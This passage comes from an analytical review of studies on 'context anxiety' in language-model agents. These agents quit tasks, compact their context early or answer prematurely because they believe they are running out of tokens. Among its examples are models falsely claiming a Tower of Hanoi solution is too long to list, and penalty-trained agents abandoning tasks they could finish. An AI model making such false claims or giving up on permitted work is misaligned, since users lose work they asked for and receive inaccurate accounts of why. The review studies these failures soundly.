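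The Apple group's results support the same conclusion. When the models it tested wrote out their moves for ten disks, the first error typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. At the number of tokens per move that the MIT study found for Claude, that is at most 2,500 tokens into the answer, far below any token limit.

A more direct test is to remove the need for a long answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is good evidence that the length of the answer was not its only problem. But the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up less than any other model in the MIT study, so a tendency to give up on long answers was never a likely cause of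 failure in the Gemini family. The same test on Sonnet 3.7 or DeepSeek R1 would be much more informative.

### A second puzzle with short answers

Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the study with the task of finding the shortest path through a grid with blocked squares. They used eight grid sizes, from 5×5 to 12×12, with 30 problems for each. Anxious traces were again less accurate, but this time the comparison did not adjust for grid size.

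The study estimates that the largest grid needs about 6,900 tokens of output, assuming the model prints the entire grid after every move. But the prompt requires only one line per move, such as "Move UP", and the 12×12 grid takes 24 moves, so the final answer would need perhaps 100 tokens. A model that claimed this was too long to list would clearly be wrong, so the grid could be a better test of context anxiety than Hanoi. The study doesn't report how often models made this claim.

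Correct answers with detected anxiety used more tokens in the Hanoi task but fewer in the grid task, although the study describes the two patterns as alike. Anxiety therefore doesn't consistently lengthen correct answers, and the 54 percent figure may be specific to Hanoi.

### Training a model not to give up

The fine-tuning experiment is the study's strongest evidence because it changes the behaviour instead of only observing it. Igbinedion and colleagues collected Hanoi solutions from several commercial models and from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They kept the correct ones with no detected anxiety and trained GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning in them, but not on the final lists of moves, so the model could not simply memorise solutions.

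For the main test, the researchers trained the model on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with three, five and seven. They also trained a control version on the same amount of data drawn from all correct solutions, including those that showed context anxiety. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of problems solved, assuming 30 problems per row.

| Test | Before training | Trained on anxiety-free solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
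|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5×5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7×7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9×9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of traces with detected anxiety fell from 5 to 2 percent with three disks, from 28 to 12 percent with five, and from 63 to 34 percent with seven. The model had not trained on puzzles of these sizes, so the drop is not just a memorised response to particular puzzles.

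The gains in accuracy on Hanoi are small. At five disks, accuracy rose by two problems out of 30 (from 76.7 to 83.3 percent), which could easily be chance. The improvement on the 5×5 grid is larger, from one problem to nine, but the control version solved seven, so most of that gain came from training on correct solutions of any kind.

The comparison with the control at five disks is more striking: the model trained on filtered data solved 25 problems and the control solved 14. The study concludes that removing the anxious solutions caused the difference. But among correct Hanoi answers, the anxious ones were longer and came more often from large puzzles, so filtering them out probably also left shorter reasoning and easier examples. A small model may learn better from such examples whether or not they mention length. A third version, trained on solutions matched for length and number of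 disks, would help separate the two explanations. The control also did much worse than the untrained model at five disks, and the study reports no repeated training runs, so something may have gone wrong in the control's run.

The 7-disk results best show whether the model could have succeeded all along. After training, the share of attempts in which the model said the answer was too long fell from 63 to 34 percent, or by about nine attempts in 30. Those statements had been wrong about the limit, since a 7-disk solution takes about 1,650 tokens. Yet the model solved only one more puzzle, and on nearly all of these puzzles it still couldn't produce a correct solution. Some of its wrong answers now ran to 38,000 tokens.

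## Two tests that supplied models with a token count

Igbinedion and colleagues never told their models how many tokens were available, so the Hanoi results can't show whether a correct count would have helped. Two studies from autumn 2026 did give models a count. *Context Language Models* (September) tested how well models estimate the length of a text with and without a hint. NVIDIA's *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (November) showed models what share of their context was in use throughout a job and let them choose when to compact it.

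### Precise answers about length

In the September test, three models received the same 50 inputs of varying length and estimated how many tokens each contained. The researchers compared the estimates with the length each model's provider reported. Some versions of the inputs also included a token count, placed 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through.

On the longer inputs, the models kept giving the same few answers, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. The researchers suspect that these figures reflect token counts the models saw in training.

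A language model can write "9,800" as easily as "about 10,000", so a precise figure may not be a measurement. Suppose a model answers 9,800 for inputs of 12,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. Its errors are 18, 51 and 67 percent, but the answer looks equally exact each time. Someone would have to compare the answers to notice that they don't change with the length of the input. Cognition could check Devin's logs for the same pattern by seeing whether Sonnet 4.5 repeats the same precise but wrong figures in sessions of very different lengths.

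GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate them. A model that underestimates how much of its window it has used will overestimate how much is left, which is the opposite of what Cognition reported for Sonnet 4.5. Poor length estimates alone therefore don't explain context anxiety, since they could just as easily make an agent carry on until it hits the limit.

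The hints improved the estimates, and later hints helped more. Arithmetic alone would produce this result even if the hints didn't improve the model's ability to judge length. The table assumes an input of 40,000 tokens and a model that misjudges any stretch of text by 40 percent.

| Position of the hint | Tokens the model must still estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 25% | 30,000 | 12,000 |
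| 50% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 75% | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Frequent updates to a token count limit how much an agent has to estimate. Anthropic's automatic tags give a new figure after every tool call, so an agent that writes 5,000 tokens between calls has to estimate only those 5,000. A 40 percent error would be 2,000 tokens, too small to matter in most jobs.

### Hiding the count from a working agent

In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) studied a similar question during real agent tasks. Their harness, VISTA, shows the agent a dashboard with the size and age of each block of its context and the remaining budget. The agent can archive a block, which replaces it with a short note and saves the exact text in a file for later.

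The researchers hid the dashboard when an agent first archived something and asked the model for the total length of its context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median error of 84 percent, the worst of four models. The other three (Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5) were off by 43 to 48 percent. With the dashboard in view, the median error was zero for all four, though they only had to copy a number. When Sonnet 4.5 had to compare the sizes of two blocks, it scored 67 percent without the dashboard and 83 percent with it.

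An error of 84 percent could be an underestimate or an overestimate. With 100,000 tokens in context, the estimate could be 16,000 or 184,000. In a 200,000-token window, the underestimate would suggest that 184,000 tokens were left, and the overestimate would suggest only 16,000. Only the overestimate matches Cognition's report.

As with its wrong estimates in Devin, it is unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 made this error because Anthropic's automatic tags didn't reach it or because it failed to use them.

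Xu and colleagues also ran whole tasks without the dashboard, using Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of 128,000 tokens. The agent kept its tools for archiving and recovering text.

| 75 tasks | With dashboard | Without dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 38 | 28 |
| Times the agent archived text | 69 | 255 |
| Times it recovered archived text | 105 | 57 |

Without the dashboard, the agent archived text nearly four times as often and retrieved it about half as often. The dashboard also shows which blocks are large, and losing that information could by itself cause a lot of extra archiving, so the result isn't clear evidence that the agent cleared space because it wrongly expected to run out.

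Suppose the context is 10,000 tokens over its limit and contains 20 blocks, one of 10,000 tokens and 19 of 2,000 each. An agent that is shown the block sizes can archive the large block and continue. An agent that picks blocks at random needs 4.5 archive actions on average and may archive mostly text it needs, even if it is shown exactly how far over the limit it is. Testing a version of the dashboard with the remaining budget but no block sizes would separate the effect of showing the budget from the effect of showing the sizes.

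### NVIDIA's experiment on compaction timing

NVIDIA researchers gave four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5) control over compaction in NOOA, the company's open-source harness. A model could replace any range of past events with a summary it wrote, and retrieve the originals later. The harness also gave the model a live indicator of how much of its context budget was in use, and warned it when it came close to the limit.

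In one benchmark, OfficeQA Pro v2, the agent answers 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures by searching a large set of documents. The other, MLE-bench Lite, has 22 machine-learning competitions. The researchers ran both with context budgets between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. The budget was a hard limit on each request. If a request exceeded it, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and after three failures it counted the answer as wrong.

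For comparison, the same models ran with ordinary compaction, in which the harness summarised older history at 80 percent of the budget. At tight budgets, some models did much better when they made the decision themselves. With a 32,000-token budget, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on OfficeQA rose from 21 to 56 percent.

In the main runs, the researchers instructed the models to consider compacting only once context usage reached 85 percent. They then removed that instruction and recorded how full the context was when each model first compacted. The table gives each model's median over tasks, with approximate token counts.

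| Model | Budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% (108,000 tokens) | 29% (37,000 tokens) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% (212,000 tokens) | 40% (102,000 tokens) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% (20,000 tokens) |

GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less. The budgets in the table differ, so the percentages don't rank the models.

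The left-hand results make this a useful test of context anxiety. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted within about two points of the level in the instruction, so they could evidently read the indicator and act on it. They had the same information when they compacted at 29 or 40 percent, so the difference probably came from how they used that information rather than from a mistake about how full the context was.

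A model could still have overestimated how much room the rest of the job would need. That seems less likely to be the full explanation, because compacting at 29 percent has no advantage over waiting until 80 percent if running out of room is the only concern.

The instruction's effect is also a reason not to read too much into a model's default behavior. *Context Language Models* reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the current context size with every tool result. Adding an instruction to compact above 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens changed when the model first compacted its context. Developers may therefore be able to change a model's timing with a one-sentence instruction, provided the model also receives a token count.

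### What early compaction cost

At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with ordinary compaction by the harness. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change.

That comparison changes both who decides on compaction and when it happens. Comparing each model with and without the instruction would better isolate the effect of timing. Still, both strategies keep the context within the same budget, and early compaction creates more chances for a summary to omit something the model could have kept, so a loss of accuracy is plausible.

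A difference of eight points on OfficeQA would be about seven questions, and the researchers caution that small differences may not be significant on benchmarks of this size. They add that a small budget is a stand-in for a long task, and that deleting the oldest events at the limit could itself affect scores. These problems matter more for the accuracy figures than for the timing, where the changes are very large.

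Opus 5.5 compacted earliest of the three models in the table and lost no measurable accuracy, so early compaction isn't harmful in itself. The effect on accuracy presumably depends on what the model puts in its summary and whether it later needs the details it left out.

### Compacting early to save money

An agent can have a good reason to keep its context short even when plenty of room remains, because each later request then includes less history and costs less. Suppose each summary reduces the context to 20,000 tokens, after which it grows steadily. An agent that compacts at 108,000 tokens sends an average of 64,000 tokens per request, while one that compacts at 37,000 sends 28,500, less than half as many.

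Kimi K3 did use fewer tokens when it managed its own context. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it processed 36 million input tokens on OfficeQA, compared with 62 million with ordinary compaction, and scored slightly higher (43 percent rather than 41 percent).

The clearest evidence for economy comes from *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models a window of a million tokens and tools to manage their own context. The harness didn't show them a remaining budget. In sessions of about 100 turns that mixed coding exercises with scientific problems, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra compacted at around 50,000 to 80,000 tokens, or 5 to 8 percent of the window. Without the tools, the sessions ended at 230,000 to 430,000 tokens, so the models wouldn't have run out of space.

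Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session, always after finishing an exercise or problem, when it no longer needed most of the files and test results from that work. Its sessions cost 34 percent less than in the cheapest Claude Code configuration the researchers tested, with about the same success on the tasks, although the percentage in use alone would suggest severe context anxiety.

The prompt partly explains this good result. It told the models to compact at task boundaries rather than after every step, since each rewrite of the history makes the provider process part of it again at full price. The harness also reminded them to review old tool results after 20,000 new tokens or 25 rounds of tool calls. So the experiment shows that Opus 5.5 can follow a good policy, but not that it chose the policy itself.

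Saving money doesn't explain every case either. GPT-6.1 Sol compacted its context about eight times per session and wrote such long summaries that it cost 16 percent more than it did in Codex with a 200,000-token window. GPT-6 Astra saved money but completed 71 of 80 scientific steps, compared with 76 when it had no tools for managing its context. A model may have learned to keep its context short without learning when doing so is useful.

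The comparison with NVIDIA's results is also evidence against a fixed threshold in Opus 5.5, whether measured in tokens or as a share of the window. The model first compacted at about 20,000 tokens (16 percent of the window) in one study, and typically compacted at 50,000 to 80,000 tokens (5 to 8 percent) in the other. The tasks and prompts differed, and either could have affected when it compacted.

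### How a length penalty could teach an agent to stop

NVIDIA's researchers suggest that training teaches models to compact early. As support, they cite Kimi K3, which received a reward of −1 during training whenever it exceeded the token budget for a problem.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of penalty in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained small Qwen3.5 models to do tasks such as operating simulated apps, with limits on tokens, tool calls or turns. They told the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn. They compared reward rules, including the −1 penalty and a milder rule that gave zero reward for any attempt that went over budget.

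The difference between these two rules can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent has nearly used up its budget. If it continues, it has a 30 percent chance of succeeding within budget, a 20 percent chance of failing within budget and a 50 percent chance of going over. Success earns 1 and failure within budget earns 0.

| Choice | Average reward if overspending earns 0 | Average reward if overspending earns −1 |
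|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Stop now | 0 | 0 |

Under the milder rule, it is always worth trying. Under the −1 rule, the agent should stop unless it is more likely to succeed within its token limit than to exceed it. An agent trained under the −1 rule could therefore give up on a task it had a fair chance of completing, even with an accurate count of its remaining tokens.

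The results fit this reasoning. Agents trained with the −1 penalty generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within budget. Averaged over eight experiments, their success rate was 6.0 points below the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the milder rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit, but they didn't test whether hesitation caused the gap.

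Before this training, the usual problem was using too many tokens. The larger untrained model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts, even though it was given the correct number of remaining tokens at every turn. Evidently, a visible countdown doesn't make every model cautious. It may have that effect mainly on models whose training attached consequences to the countdown, which would fit Anthropic's experience with its own models.

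However, the penalty doesn't fully explain early *compaction*. Lamb and colleagues counted every token the agent generated, so writing a summary adds to the count without removing earlier tokens from it. The penalty would encourage the agent to finish sooner, not to compact sooner. If Kimi K3's training counted tokens in the same way, its early compaction would need another explanation, such as a general habit of brevity that carries over to compaction. NVIDIA's researchers offer the link only as a possibility, and they don't know in detail how the four models were trained.

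### Opus 5.5's response to a warning

Opus 5.5's behaviour when space really was short is what most resembles Cognition's report in NVIDIA's study. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, the researchers followed each model from its first warning until it either compacted or gave a final answer. Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and answered. The other three models mostly compacted, often after some preparation. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol first read the tool's instructions in 69 percent of cases.

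The warning gave Opus 5.5 accurate information about the remaining space, but the model could have made more room and continued. If it answered too early, its mistake was to treat the end of the context window as the end of the task. Anthropic's notice about automatic compaction is meant to prevent that mistake.

On OfficeQA, Opus 5.5 scored worse at small budgets when it managed its own context than when the harness compacted for it. Premature answers could explain this, as could the harness deleting old events when the agent failed to make room in time. An agent should answer early if it already has the evidence it needs, and the share of early answers that were correct would help show how often it did.

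The instruction to wait may have contributed. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, waiting until 85 percent are used leaves 9,600, and one long document could use them up. Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4 percent of tasks with the instruction but regularly without it, and it compacted competently in the study by Busch and colleagues, so it can use such tools. The instruction may have prevented unnecessary summaries while leaving the model little room to write a necessary one.

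### A false limit that did not stop the agent

Unlike these experiments, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested a model with a false number. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to repair 136 faulty programs, with four attempts at each under every condition. Some prompts stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two tries at a repair. In one condition the harness didn't enforce that limit and let the agent use up to 40,000 tokens.

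| Prompt | Limit the harness enforced | Repaired | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a budget | 40,000 | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget of 1,532 tokens | 40,000 | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| No mention of a budget | 1,532 | 53.5% | 630 |
| An unrelated sentence | 1,532 | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget of 1,532 tokens | 1,532 | 57.9% | 609 |

The second row shows slightly more repairs than the first, which suggests that a low number in the prompt is not enough to make an agent quit. The agent used on average six times its stated budget. Token use fell by 8 percent, but 15 fewer attempts reached the 40,000-token ceiling, which could explain the whole reduction.

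The design gave the agent little chance to quit, though. After each failed repair, the harness sent the program back for another try, for up to ten turns. The model could give up early only by replying three times without code. A model that would have declared the job finished in Devin might have kept going here because the harness kept returning the program. The tasks were also short, and Nabi and colleagues warn that larger models, which follow instructions differently, might react differently to a stated budget.

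Under the enforced limit, they also compared a running countdown with a neutral message at the same point in each turn. The agent repaired 58.0 percent of programs with the countdown and 58.7 percent with the neutral message. With 138 attempts in each group, the difference was one repair, and the test could have missed a real effect of several percentage points.

The unrelated sentence is the most useful part of the design. It stated only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, yet it raised the repair rate by 7.2 points over a prompt with no added sentence. The true budget statement raised the rate by 4.4 points, which would have looked like a benefit of knowing the budget if the unrelated sentence had not been tested too. Developers could make the same mistake with Anthropic's suggested reassurance that ample context remains. If they compare it only with a prompt that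 leaves it out, they can't tell whether the agent responded to the information about its context or to the presence of an extra sentence.
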